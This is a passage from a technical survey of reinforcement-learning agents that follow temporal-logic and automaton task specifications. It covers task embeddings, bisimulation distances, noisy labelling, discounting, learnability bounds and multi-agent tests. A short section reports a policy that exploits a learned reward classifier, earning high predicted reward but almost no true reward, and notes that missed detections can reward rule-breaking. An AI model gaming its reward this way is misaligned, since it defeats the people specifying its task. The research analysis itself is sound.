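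The step counts are disappointing, since the method's main attraction is that the policy is conditioned on the whole task. On the six small tasks on which Jackermeier and Abate also tested GCRL-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time, the embedding policy took between 11% fewer and 16% more steps than GCRL-LTL. It completed more episodes, perhaps including harder ones that raised its average step count, but nothing suggests that it consistently found shorter routes. The embeddings may contain too little about later steps, or most RAD tasks may be so short that learning to plan ahead brings little benefit. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from ordinary differences in how well the two policies learned to steer.

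The two large automata have more than ten states, the most the encoder saw in pretraining. Neither task is a list of separate requirements, so the user cannot split it into smaller DFAs. Success rates also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of more than 30 points, which suggests that generalisation beyond ten states depends partly on luck. DeepLTL avoids the problem because even a large automaton can have short paths like the sequences its policy trained on.

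The advantage could reverse for automata with too many paths to list. The encoder processes each state and transition once per round, regardless of how many paths pass through them, so it would still produce an action where DeepLTL's search times out. Jackermeier and Abate did not include such a task in this comparison.

### New symbols and endless tasks

Neither the encoder nor the policy can handle a symbol outside its alphabet, because each symbol has a fixed position in the features of the transition nodes and there is no position for an extra one. The default version of the released encoder accepts at most ten states and ten symbols, according to the PyPI page for its software package, *rad-embeddings*. Within that limit, users can choose what each symbol means. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the encoder for the room, with four kinds of event, and for LetterWorld, with ten letters.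 They had to train a new policy for each, because only the policy connects symbols to things in the environment.

Ten symbols are also too few for even four propositions that can be true together, because each of the sixteen combinations needs its own symbol.

Users also cannot specify endless tasks, because no DFA can represent them. They could instead ask a patrol robot for a fixed number of rounds between blue and green, but a DFA for five rounds needs eleven states, one more than the released encoder accepts.

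## Guaranteeing that different tasks receive different embeddings

Suppose an encoder gives "blue, then green" and "green, then blue" the same vector, and the agent stands midway between a blue zone on its left and a green zone on its right. The policy receives the same input for both tasks, so it must act the same way. If it goes left, it can complete "blue, then green", because the embedding changes once the agent reaches blue. For the other task, reaching blue changes nothing, so when the agent gets back to the middle, its input is the same as at the start and it turns left again. A policy that sometimes moved at random would eventually reach green, but it would waste steps on both tasks. More training cannot fix this, because the input does not show which of the two tasks the agent has been given.

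The 2024 pretraining encourages the encoder to separate these two tasks, which start with different symbols, but not to separate "blue, then green" from "blue, then magenta", which both start with blue. In 2025, Yalcinkaya and colleagues replaced this pretraining with a method that compares tasks in pairs. They proved that, under certain conditions, the new method gives every task its own embedding.

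### When two automata describe the same task

The encoder does not need to separate automata that differ only in how the user drew them. Two DFAs are bisimilar, meaning that they behave identically, if there is a way to pair their states that meets three conditions:

- The two initial states form a pair.
- In every pair, both states accept, both reject, or neither does either.
- For every pair and every symbol, the two next states also form a pair.

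A user might draw the running example with two failure states, one for touching yellow before blue and one for touching it afterwards. This five-state DFA is bisimilar to the original because both failure states pair with "fail" and each remaining state pairs with its counterpart.

No such pairing exists between the DFAs for "blue, then green" and "green, then blue". Their initial states would have to form a pair. Blue moves the first DFA to its second state and leaves the other at its start, so those two states would also have to form a pair. Green then completes the first task but not the other, which breaks the second condition.

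Two plan DFAs are bisimilar exactly when their minimal forms are identical apart from state names. Comparing minimal forms gives only a yes-or-no result, though, and a network learns more easily from a number that measures how different two tasks are.

### The distance between two tasks

Yalcinkaya and colleagues define such a number by treating tasks as the states of an environment. A DFA space is a set of DFAs with a shared alphabet and at most n states each. It must contain every DFA that progression can produce from its members, as well as the one-state DFAs "accepted" and "rejected". For the running example, the smallest DFA space has four members: the whole task, "green, avoiding yellow", "accepted" and "rejected".

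The actions in this environment are symbols. Choosing a symbol σ in task A leads to A/σ, the task that remains. The reward R(A, σ) is 1 if that task is "accepted", −1 if it is "rejected", and 0 otherwise. The distance between two tasks is then

d(A, B) = max over σ of [ |R(A, σ) − R(B, σ)| + γ d(A/σ, B/σ) ].

The program feeds the same symbols to both tasks and searches for the sequence that makes their rewards differ most. The discount factor γ gives later differences less weight. The resulting distance is a bisimulation metric, so it is zero exactly when the two states of the environment are bisimilar.

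The distance between "blue, then green" and "green, then blue" takes three steps to calculate. Let γ be 0.9.

1. Compare "accepted" with "blue". Every symbol leads from "accepted" back to itself, so by the definition above it earns 1 each time. If blue never appears, the other task earns nothing. The distance is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.
2. Compare "green" with "green, then blue". Green completes the first task and leaves "blue" of the second. The distance is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
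3. Compare "blue, then green" with "green, then blue". Blue earns nothing in either task and leaves the pair from step 2, so the distance is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Starting with green gives the same result, and any other symbol only causes delay.

"Blue, then green" and "blue, then magenta" are also 9 apart, although they start with the same symbol. The distance therefore depends on later steps that the 2024 pretraining could ignore. Even two eight-step sequences that differ only in their last symbol are 0.9⁷ × 10 ≈ 4.8 apart.

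### Training the encoder on pairs

Calculating every distance exactly in a large DFA space would take far too long, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues train a network to approximate the distances. The encoder is again a GATv2 graph network, trained on RAD DFAs. They scale each embedding to length 1 and use the Euclidean distance between two embeddings as the estimate of d.

Each episode starts with two random DFAs. A policy reads both embeddings and chooses a symbol, and the program applies the symbol to both DFAs. PPO trains the policy to find symbols that expose a difference. At the same time, the encoder learns to bring its estimate for the current pair closer to

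|R(A, σ) − R(B, σ)| + γ × (the estimated distance between the next two tasks).

In their experiments, Yalcinkaya and colleagues departed from the formula by training the policy on the signed difference R(A, σ) − R(B, σ) to break the symmetry between the two tasks. The policy therefore learns to choose symbols that favour the first task, which changes some distances. For example, only green distinguishes "blue" from "blue or green". If "blue" comes first, green would favour the second task, so the best policy avoids it and the encoder's target distance is 0. In the opposite order, the policy chooses green and the target is 10. The distance between two vectors is the same in both orders, so the encoder cannot match both targets and probably learns a distance in between. The two tasks still get different embeddings, provided that training includes both orders, but their distance is no longer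 the one in the theorem.

The usage example for the released encoder on PyPI is consistent with this. It compares "token 1, then token 2, avoiding token 9" with "token 9" and returns token 1 as the symbol that distinguishes them. Token 9 would fail the first task and immediately complete the second, which is the largest possible difference, but it favours the second task rather than the first. The follow-up paper *Learning Task-Conditioned Policies with Natural Language and Graph Embeddings of Formal Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2025) describes the training as a "bisimulation game" and uses the signed difference in the game's definition.

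Researchers had already used bisimulation metrics to encode observations, but *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the embeddings in one well-known method can explode or collapse. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proposes several remedies, including limiting the length of the vectors. Here, scaling every embedding to length 1 prevents an explosion, but the embeddings can still collapse, leaving many tasks at nearly the same point.

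### What the uniqueness theorem requires

The proof begins with a result about environments without randomness, such as a DFA space. Repeatedly applying the formula for d to any initial estimate of the distances makes the estimates converge to a single solution, which is a bisimulation metric. Each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it to less than 1% of its original size.

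The uniqueness theorem applies this result to the trained encoder. It has three conditions:

- All the tasks are plan DFAs from one finite DFA space.
- The encoder has enough capacity, meaning that some setting of its weights gives every distinct task its own embedding.
- Training finds the exact maximum of its objective, which combines the policy's PPO objective with the negative squared error of the distances.

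Under these conditions, two DFAs have the same embedding if and only if they are bisimilar. Therefore, in any environment and with any labelling function, the best policy conditioned on embeddings is as good as the best policy conditioned on the DFAs. The theorem does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best embedding-conditioned policy.

With the rewards as defined, the proof has a small gap. In a task that every symbol completes, each symbol gives a reward of 1 and leads to "accepted". The same is true in "accepted" itself, so the distance between the two is 0, although one DFA starts in an accepting state and the other does not. This exception is harmless because a policy cannot do anything wrong in either task.

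The 2025 encoder may not meet the capacity condition, because it runs only n rounds of message passing for a DFA with n states. According to *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it still represented transitions as separate nodes, so each step of a task takes up two links. A four-step reach-avoid sequence has six states and therefore gets six rounds, but the node for its fourth symbol is seven links from the initial state. If the encoder works as described, two such sequences that differ only in that symbol must receive identical embeddings, however long it is trained. The later encoder for teams does not have this problem.

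The third condition is also doubtful. Yalcinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that PPO usually finds the best solution but is not guaranteed to.

### Distances that do not fit

Even perfect training could not reproduce the exact distances. "Accepted" and "rejected" are 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20 apart, but two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Multiplying all the rewards by a small enough constant would bring the distances within this limit without changing which of them are zero.

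The number of dimensions causes a second problem, which rescaling cannot solve. Blue completes "reach blue" but not "reach green", so the distance between these tasks is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The calculation is the same for any two symbols, so all tasks of the form "reach x" are equally far apart. In a plane, at most three points can be equally far apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and in a space with k dimensions, at most k + 1 can. The 2024 embeddings have 32 dimensions, so they allow at most 33 such points.

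Twelve symbols give only twelve tasks of this form, which fit easily in 32 dimensions. But a task can also be to reach any symbol in a given set, such as "blue or green". Twelve symbols have 4,094 non-empty proper subsets, and the corresponding tasks are all 10 apart from each other, so no 32-dimensional encoder can reproduce these distances, even after rescaling.

Every task can still have a different embedding. Two random vectors of length 1 in 32 dimensions are usually between 1.1 and 1.6 apart, so there is room for 4,094 different points at unequal distances. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) proves that a related metric can be embedded in a finite-dimensional space with little distortion. However, the proof of uniqueness assumes that the embedding distances equal the exact ones, while the capacity condition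 only requires the embeddings to be different. An encoder that gets the distances slightly wrong may still separate every task, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Learnable in principle

Yalcinkaya and colleagues also prove that a policy conditioned on DFAs is learnable in the PAC-MDP sense. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, in any finite environment and for any ε > 0 and any p between 0 and 1, its policy is more than ε below the optimum on at most N steps, with probability at least 1 − p. N must be polynomial in the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, 1/ε, 1/p and 1/(1 − γ).

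By the theorem, any such algorithm also works when the policy is conditioned on tasks from a DFA space D, with |S| × |D| in place of |S|. This is because combining a finite environment with a finite set of tasks gives another finite environment, and the algorithm works in every finite environment. LTL objectives in general have no such guarantee, because some cannot be checked in finite time.

The weakness is that |D| is very large. In a DFA with ten states, two of them final, the transitions of the other eight can vary. With twelve symbols, those eight states have 8 × 12 = 96 transitions, each of which can lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10⁹⁶ possible transition tables. Many describe the same task with different state names, but counting these only once reduces the total by a factor of at most 7! = 5,040, because only the seven states that are neither initial nor final can be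 renamed. Nearly all random tables of this size are already minimal, so merging equivalent states removes few more, and about 2 × 10⁹² different tasks remain.

A bound that is polynomial in this number does not show that training is practical, because even an algorithm that needed only one step per task would never finish. The proof treats every task as a separate problem, so it does not account for what a policy learns on one task and reuses on another, which is the reason for training a single policy. It also requires a finite number of environment states, so it does not apply to ZoneEnv, where positions and speeds are continuous.

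If an encoder with 32-dimensional output placed all 2 × 10⁹² tasks on the unit sphere, some pairs of embeddings would have to be within 0.003 of each other. They would still be different, as the uniqueness theorem requires, but a policy network might not respond to so small a difference.

### What the experiments found

Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained the encoder on RAD DFAs with at most ten states. They then sampled new reach, reach-avoid and RAD tasks, including some with 11 to 20 states, and found that no two different tasks in the sample had the same embedding to within 10⁻⁸.

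This is encouraging for tasks larger than those in training, but it is a weak test of uniqueness. Two random DFAs usually differ in many places, and even an untrained graph network would probably give them different vectors. The pairs most likely to collide are nearly identical, and random sampling almost never produces them. If each step of a sequence has one of twelve symbols to reach and one of the other eleven to avoid, two random sequences agree on their first three steps about once in 2.3 million pairs. The test would therefore probably miss the four-step sequences that the encoder may be unable to tell apart. A better test would change a single late transition in a DFA and compare the embeddings before and after the change.

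Sampling also cannot rule out rare collisions among 2 × 10⁹² tasks. If a million random pairs contained no collisions, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in every million pairs collide, which would still allow an enormous number of collisions.

In an experiment with five random seeds, policies learned reach-avoid tasks with three to six states better with the new embeddings than with those from the 2024 pretraining. Yalcinkaya and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correctness of the embeddings. But the new encoder also uses one message-passing round per state instead of a fixed eight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. They also did not measure how often the 2024 embeddings collide. The new method may help because it arranges tasks more usefully, even if the old embeddings were already distinct.

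The follow-up paper suggests that the arrangement matters. Yalcinkaya and colleagues compared automaton embeddings with embeddings of English instructions from Qwen3, a language model. To match the two, they had a language model describe each DFA in English and then translate the description back into a DFA. They kept the description only if the resulting DFA was equivalent to the original. They trained one policy with each type of embedding for a million steps in a small grid world, and both policies received a new embedding whenever the task changed.

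| Training tasks | Test tasks | Automaton embeddings | English embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 reach-avoid | the same 400 | 100% | 72% |
| 400 reach-avoid | unfamiliar reach-avoid | 97% | 60% |
| 100 reach-avoid | the same 100 | 100% | 96% |
| 100 reach-avoid | unfamiliar reach-avoid | 93% | 55% |

The English instructions describe different tasks in different words, so their embeddings are presumably distinct. The policy that used them succeeded 96% of the time on the set of 100 tasks, which shows that it could tell most of those tasks apart, but it did much worse on unfamiliar ones. Distinct embeddings make it possible to learn every task, but generalising to new tasks also requires similar tasks to have similar embeddings. Most of the tasks in this experiment had only one step, because the language model had trouble describing larger automata, so the results provide little evidence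 about long tasks.

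## What the methods assume about labels, observations, objectives and specifications

Nearly all the methods described so far assume a single agent and a labelling function that is known, correct and fixed. If the automaton receives the wrong labels, even a perfect embedding of the task is no use. Most of the methods also assume that the agent can see everything it needs, that discounted reward is a good substitute for satisfying the specification, and that the specification describes what the user wants.

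### When a detector misses yellow

Suppose the detector in the running example misses each of the robot's entries into yellow with probability 5%, independently of the others. If the robot enters yellow once in each of ten episodes, the chance that at least one violation goes unrecorded is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. When the detector misses an entry, the automaton does not move to "fail", and the program may count the task as a success. If this happens in training, the policy receives a reward for breaking the rule.

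False alarms also do damage, because the automaton cannot leave "fail". If the detector mistakenly reports yellow on one step in a thousand, a robot that needs 300 steps has a 26% chance of being marked as failing a task it carried out correctly. A false report of blue moves the automaton to q₁, so the robot heads for green without having been to blue. The automaton does not re-evaluate earlier labels, so one mistake affects the rest of the episode.

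Real detectors rarely make independent errors. Suppose the robot spends five steps in a yellow zone and the detector misses yellow on half of all steps. The detector misses the whole visit about 3% of the time if its errors are independent, but 50% of the time if they come from a shadow that covers the zone in half of all episodes.

A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions also give out rewards. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking its state with an unreliable detector. The naive method accepts the detector's best guess at each step. The second keeps a probability for every machine state and updates these probabilities as though the detector's errors were independent. The third trains a network to predict the machine state directly from everything the agent has observed.

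In one test, a mining robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but could not reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If the robot digs once in a cell with a 30% chance of gold, the second method estimates a 30% probability that it has gold. The estimate rises to 51% after a second dig in the same cell, and is 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The true probability stays at 30%, because every dig in that cell gives the same metal. Agents trained with this method repeatedly dug in one cell. In a driving task, agents trained with the naive method often reversed through red lights, with the signal out of view of their forward-facing camera.

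The third method performed about as well as an agent with the true labels, but it needed training data marked with the correct machine states. In most of the tests, this data came from 2,000 episodes of a single task. That is a serious obstacle for a goal-conditioned policy, which would need a tracker that worked for any automaton a user might supply. The first two methods need only a detector for each proposition, so they transfer to new tasks more easily. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained on the driving task, detected propositions there nearly as well as a network trained for the purpose.

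In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has noisy labels and must also work out the task. Their program converts each sensor reading into a probability that the event happened. This matters most for rare events. If the label "yellow" is true on 1% of steps, and the sensor catches 95% of these but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the others, an alarm is correct only 49% of the time. The program then searches for a reward machine that explains the recorded episodes, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty, and searches again when a new episode doesn't seem to fit. The resulting agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. But each machine describes one task, so the method does not yet produce a policy that can follow new instructions.

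### Learning what the symbols mean

A program can also learn the labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* trains a network to recognise propositions in images while training a policy to follow LTL formulas. The network learns from the formula, the images and the reward at the end of each episode, without being given correct labels.

This works because the automaton can process probabilities. Suppose that in q₀ of the running example, the network gives an image a probability of 0.8 of showing blue and 0.2 of showing open ground. The automaton is then in q₁ with probability 0.8 and in q₀ with probability 0.2. If the next image has a probability of 0.9 of showing green and 0.1 of showing yellow, the probabilities become 0.72 for "done", 0.10 for "fail" and 0.18 for q₀. If the episode ends with a reward of 1, training makes "done"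 more likely by raising the network's estimates for blue in the first image and green in the second.

A single task may not contain enough information for a network to learn to tell objects apart from rewards. If the agent must visit an egg and a pickaxe in either order, a network that confuses the two objects predicts every reward correctly. Training on many formulas helps because some require the egg first or forbid the pickaxe.

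In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, learned labels worked almost as well as true ones. On tasks that required avoiding something throughout, the average reward was 0.990 with learned labels, compared with 0.992 for LTL2Action with true labels. The recurrent networks of Kuo and colleagues, without true labels, scored 0.031. In a version of FlatWorld with random layouts, the learned labels were more than 95% accurate, and success on the basic tasks without prohibitions was again almost the same as with true labels. On sets of more sequences than in training, the average reward was 0.930 with learned labels and 0.983 with true labels. No method learned the FlatWorld tasks with prohibitions, even with true labels, so label errors do not explain those failures.

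The agent needs a labelling function only during training, when the reward depends on whether it has actually satisfied or violated the formula. In a simulator, the true labelling function determines this. On a robot, a person watching might judge it instead.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled, recorded trajectories instead of outside rewards. It trains a classifier for each proposition on these trajectories, and the agent uses the classifiers to track its reward machine and calculate its own rewards. In a simulated robotics environment with two drawers and three boxes, the robot learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed it handling more than one. The classifiers can be reused, but the method trains a new policy for each task, so it isn't zero-shot.

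Calculating rewards from learned labels is risky because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that increases the reward, including behaviour that fools the classifier. In the same experiments, this happened to a rival method that used one network to predict the reward for a whole task. In the drawer environment, its policy earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. Classifiers for single propositions were much more reliable, probably because each learned something simpler from far more examples.

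### What the agent cannot see

The product MDP gives a policy a record of its progress through the task, but not of what it has seen in the environment. Suppose the robot can see only what is in front of it and passes a green zone on its way to blue. When it reaches blue, the automaton moves to q₁, which records that green is next but not where green was, so a policy without memory has to search for it again.

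Seeing only part of the state also makes it harder for the agent to track the task. The agent that reverses through a junction does not know whether the light was red, so it cannot know whether the automaton should be in "fail". The usual model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. Li and colleagues (2024) prove that tracking a reward machine with unreliable labels is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state.

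They also prove that hiding the labels doesn't change the best achievable result if the agent can see the full environment state. The labels depend only on what the agent sees and does, so in principle it can learn to work them out. If the agent sees only part of the state, hiding the labels can make the best achievable result worse, because a correct label such as "you have just run a red light" can contain information the agent can't get any other way.

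In theory, an agent can act well in a POMDP by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that finding the best policy over beliefs is undecidable in general for the Büchi objectives that come from LTL. This means no program can solve every case, even with a complete model of the environment. With full observability and a known finite model, standard algorithms can solve the corresponding problem exactly.

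Practical methods therefore use memory that is not ideal but works well enough. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues built an agent for games in which the player reads room descriptions and types commands. The agent stores what it knows about the world as a graph of objects and relations, infers from the graph which propositions are true, and uses progression to update an LTL formula for the instructions. An earlier agent with the same kind of memory scored no worse without the instructions in its input, which suggests that it had been ignoring them. The new agent scored higher, and progression was one of the main reasons.

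But memory alone may not be enough. In the 2024 experiments with reward machines, a recurrent network given only the observations made little progress on any of the harder tasks. Giving an agent the task's structure evidently helped it learn what to remember.

Guo and colleagues limited the agent's view to half of the environment but still assumed a known labelling function. Their test therefore does not measure how well the policies would cope with limited sight if they could also lose track of the task.

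### Probability or speed

An LTL formula is either satisfied or not, so the natural aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying it, but most policies in this field maximise discounted reward. Yalcinkaya and colleagues interpret a discount factor of γ as a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends after each step. If satisfying the formula gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the expected discounted reward is then the probability of satisfying it before this random ending. The ending would come after 500 steps on average with ZoneEnv's discount factor of 0.998, but after about 17 with LetterWorld's 0.94.

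For endless tasks, the deadline implied by discounting can distort the policy badly. Suppose one patrol robot always completes a round every 50 steps. Another has a 0.6 probability of completing a round every 5 steps forever, and otherwise gets stuck before finishing its first. With a reward of 1 per round and γ = 0.99, the expected return is about 1.5 for the reliable robot and 11.6 for the fast one, so ordinary discounting strongly favours the fast robot even though it fails 40% of the time.

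Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues introduced, corrects this by discounting once per visit to an accepting state instead of once per step. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, however long the agent takes between them. The reliable robot's return is now 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 and the fast robot's is 60, in proportion to their chances of success.

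Jackermeier and Abate adapt a theorem of Voloshin and colleagues to policies that handle many formulas. If a policy maximises the eventually discounted reward, its average probability of satisfying the formulas falls short of the best possible by at most

2 log(1/γ) × sup O,

where O is the expected number of visits to accepting states in episodes that do not satisfy the formula, and "sup" takes the largest value over all policies. These visits matter because they earn reward without leading to success. If no policy averages more than five of them, γ = 0.99 gives a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points and γ = 0.999 at most 1.

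In the running example, the automaton can't leave "done", so a failed episode never visits an accepting state. O is therefore 0, and the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of success. The bound may be useless for a patrol that must also avoid yellow. A robot with a 1% risk of touching yellow between visits averages 100 visits before it fails. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 2, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

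Eventual discounting does not reward speed. For the task F blue, a policy that reaches blue in ten steps has the same return as one that takes ten thousand. This is why DeepLTL discounts every step instead.

Maximising the probability of success has its own weakness on endless tasks. If a patrol robot has any constant risk of touching yellow, it will almost surely touch it eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. By that measure, a robot that fails once in a hundred rounds is no better than one that fails once in ten. Eventual discounting separates them, giving returns of about 50 and 9 with γ = 0.99.

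### Which objectives can be learned with a guarantee

Even with a perfect labelling function and full observability, reinforcement learning cannot provide a PAC guarantee for most LTL formulas. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a formula is PAC-learnable only if some fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether an episode satisfies it. "Blue now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F blue does not, because an agent that hasn't reached blue after a million steps may still reach it later. The running example fails for the same reason.

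The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In the first, the agent starts in a state g with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment the actions are swapped. An agent that always chooses the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, while one that always chooses the wrong action is certain to fail. But the agent has to see at least one move out of g to know which action is right, and the chance of this in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 steps give a chance of about 1%. For any fixed N, a small enough p makes this chance arbitrarily small.

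Discounting avoids the problem by giving slow success almost no value. With γ = 0.998 and p at one in a million, the right action is worth only about 0.0005, so an agent that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. This is why the PAC guarantee of Yalcinkaya and colleagues can hold for discounted rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives the general principle in its title. An objective is computably continuous if, for any required accuracy, a program can compute how many initial steps of any episode are enough to determine the objective's value to that accuracy.

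Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that some LTL specifications have no PAC algorithm. They note that earlier researchers obtained guarantees with extra knowledge, such as the smallest non-zero transition probability or which transitions are possible. In the example above, an agent that knew p was at least 0.001 would need about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing a move out of g. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) offers a guarantee for full LTL, but given the impossibility proof, that guarantee must depend on some property of the environment that the standard definition leaves out.

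These results rule out a guarantee, made before training and for every possible environment, that a policy will succeed 98% of the time, but a policy can still reach that rate in ZoneEnv. Testing after training can give a weaker assurance. If a policy commits no violations in 500 random test episodes, its violation rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, provided that later episodes are of the same kind and length. No finite test can give the same assurance about a patrol that goes on forever.

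### From an instruction to a formula

In most of the experiments, researchers write the formulas themselves or draw them from templates. If a user makes a request in ordinary language, a person or program has to translate it into a formula. Tuli and colleagues found that GPT-3 could translate the instructions in their text games into LTL from as few as six examples. Li and colleagues show in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that the later models GPT-4o and o3 can turn descriptions of rewards into reward machines without any examples.

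These demonstrations show that translation is possible, but a usable system must also translate long requests reliably. A model that translated each requirement correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of a six-part request right only 74% of the time. The games also generate their text from templates, so the wording is more regular than a person's would be.

A translation can also look right and mean something else. For example, Tuli and colleagues write "Get the red potato while not holding the knife" as F potato ∧ G ¬knife, where each proposition is true while the player has the object. This formula forbids holding the knife at any time, so the agent could not pick it up afterwards to chop the potato. The table compares the formula with three alternatives. In episode A, the agent takes the potato and then the knife. In B, it takes the knife, puts it down and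 takes the potato. In C, it takes the potato while holding the knife, then puts the knife down.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F potato ∧ G ¬knife | violated | violated | violated |
| ¬knife U potato | satisfied | violated | violated |
| ¬potato U (potato ∧ ¬knife) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| F (potato ∧ ¬knife) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The third formula is probably closest to the English, because it requires the agent not to be holding the knife when it first gets the potato. But a user might have meant any of the four. Each has a correct automaton, and a policy could follow that automaton perfectly and still do something the user did not want. Showing the user a few short episodes like these and asking which are acceptable would expose the difference more reliably than showing the formula.

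The propositions can also be ambiguous. Li and colleagues (2025) list this as a remaining risk of their approach, because a formal language is precise only about how its symbols combine. "Lift the red box" becomes a clear reward machine once "lifted" is a proposition, but someone still has to decide whether a box tilted on one edge counts as lifted.

### How realistic the tests are

Most of the evidence comes from LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and FlatWorld, where a task consists of visiting some places and avoiding others. These environments vary in difficulty. Guo and colleagues left FlatWorld out of their experiments because its layout never changes and the agent observes only its own position, so a policy can memorise where everything is. When they enlarged the zones in ZoneEnv and added more zones to avoid, every method they tested performed worse.

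Some tests use robots with more complicated bodies. Guo and colleagues use a four-legged robot with 40 numbers describing its own state, compared with 12 for the standard ZoneEnv robot. The four-legged robot can also fall on its head, which ends the episode whatever the formula requires. They think these falls contributed to DeepLTL's poor results with this robot, because DeepLTL treats a fall as one more penalty while GenZ-LTL treats it as a constraint.

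Other tests involve handling objects. PlatoLTL's simulated arm moves cubes. The robot in the drawer environment learned to hold up a box for more than twice as long as in the best recording it had seen. It was less reliable when it had to find and then lift the green box, which might be in a closed drawer, succeeding 61% of the time.

All of these tests took place in simulation, which makes several of the assumptions above easy to satisfy. The position of every object is available in the simulator, so exact labels are easy to compute. Simulation is also fast enough for Guo and colleagues to train each policy on 15 million steps in about three hours. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need more than 17 days without a break, and it would have to enter forbidden zones to learn about them. For a self-driving car, Guo and colleagues suggest using existing vision software to mark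 lanes, cars and pedestrians in the camera and lidar data, then passing the policy only what it must reach or avoid. The labels would then be unreliable again, since the vision software would sometimes miss a pedestrian.

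## From one agent to a team

All the methods so far train a policy for one agent and treat everything else as its environment. This approach fails when agents depend on each other. Suppose the door to a room stays open only while someone stands on a button outside. Agent 1 has to reach a token (a numbered square) inside the room, and Agent 2 has its own task elsewhere.

When agent 1 steps into the doorway, the result depends on whether agent 2 stays on the button. An MDP cannot represent this, because its transition probabilities depend only on the state and the agent's own action. If agent 1 treats agent 2 as part of the environment, those probabilities change as agent 2 learns. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) describes such an environment as appearing non-stationary. A single controller could choose every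 agent's move instead, but with five possible moves per agent, it would have to choose among 25 combinations for two agents and 625 for four.

An agent's own automaton also no longer contains all the history the agent needs. For example, agent 2 should stand on the button if agent 1 still has to enter the room and otherwise continue its own task, but agent 2's automaton is in the same state in both cases.

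Assigning rewards is also a problem. If both agents receive a reward only when both tasks are complete, agent 2 has trouble learning whether standing on the button helped. But if each agent receives a reward only for its own task, agent 2 has no incentive to stand there.

A user can write one specification for the whole team by giving each agent its own propositions, such as blue₁ for "agent 1 is in a blue zone". The sizes of the agents' automata then multiply, as they do when one DFA combines several requirements. If each of n agents is given the running example's task, and all failures share one state, the joint automaton has 3ⁿ + 1 states, which is 10 for two agents, 82 for four and 59,050 for ten.

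### Single-agent policies in a team

In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) trained three methods from earlier sections, GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, on one robot in ZoneEnv, then put two robots with the same policy in one environment. A program built the automaton for the team's formula, took the shortest path to acceptance, and gave each robot the parts of each step that concerned it. A central coordinator tracked progress. The test ignored collisions between robots. Each cell gives the success rate and the violation rate.

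| Team task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each robot has its own zones to visit and avoid | 60% / 15% | 63% / 19% | 80% / 6% |
| Cooperative: both robots must be in the same colour at the same time, three times | 44% / 4% | 51% / 2% | 69% / 1% |
| Mixed | 63% / 9% | 57% / 17% | 80% / 5% |

The measured success rate on the independent tasks was 80%, and most failures came from running out of time. GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time on ordinary single-robot tasks in the same benchmark, so two robots that never affected each other would both succeed about 96% of the time. The choice of path may explain the gap. In the joint automaton, a path on which both robots finish a step at the same moment is shorter than one on which they finish in turn, so following the shortest path can require them to finish together even when the formula does not.

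Nearly all the failures on the cooperative tasks were timeouts. A policy trained alone learns to reach a zone but never has to wait there for another agent. Guo and colleagues point out that some tasks require an agent to know a teammate's progress, for example when it must delay its move until the teammate has finished something. They left LTL2Action and automaton embeddings out of the test because it is unclear how to divide a team's formula or embedding into tasks for individual agents.

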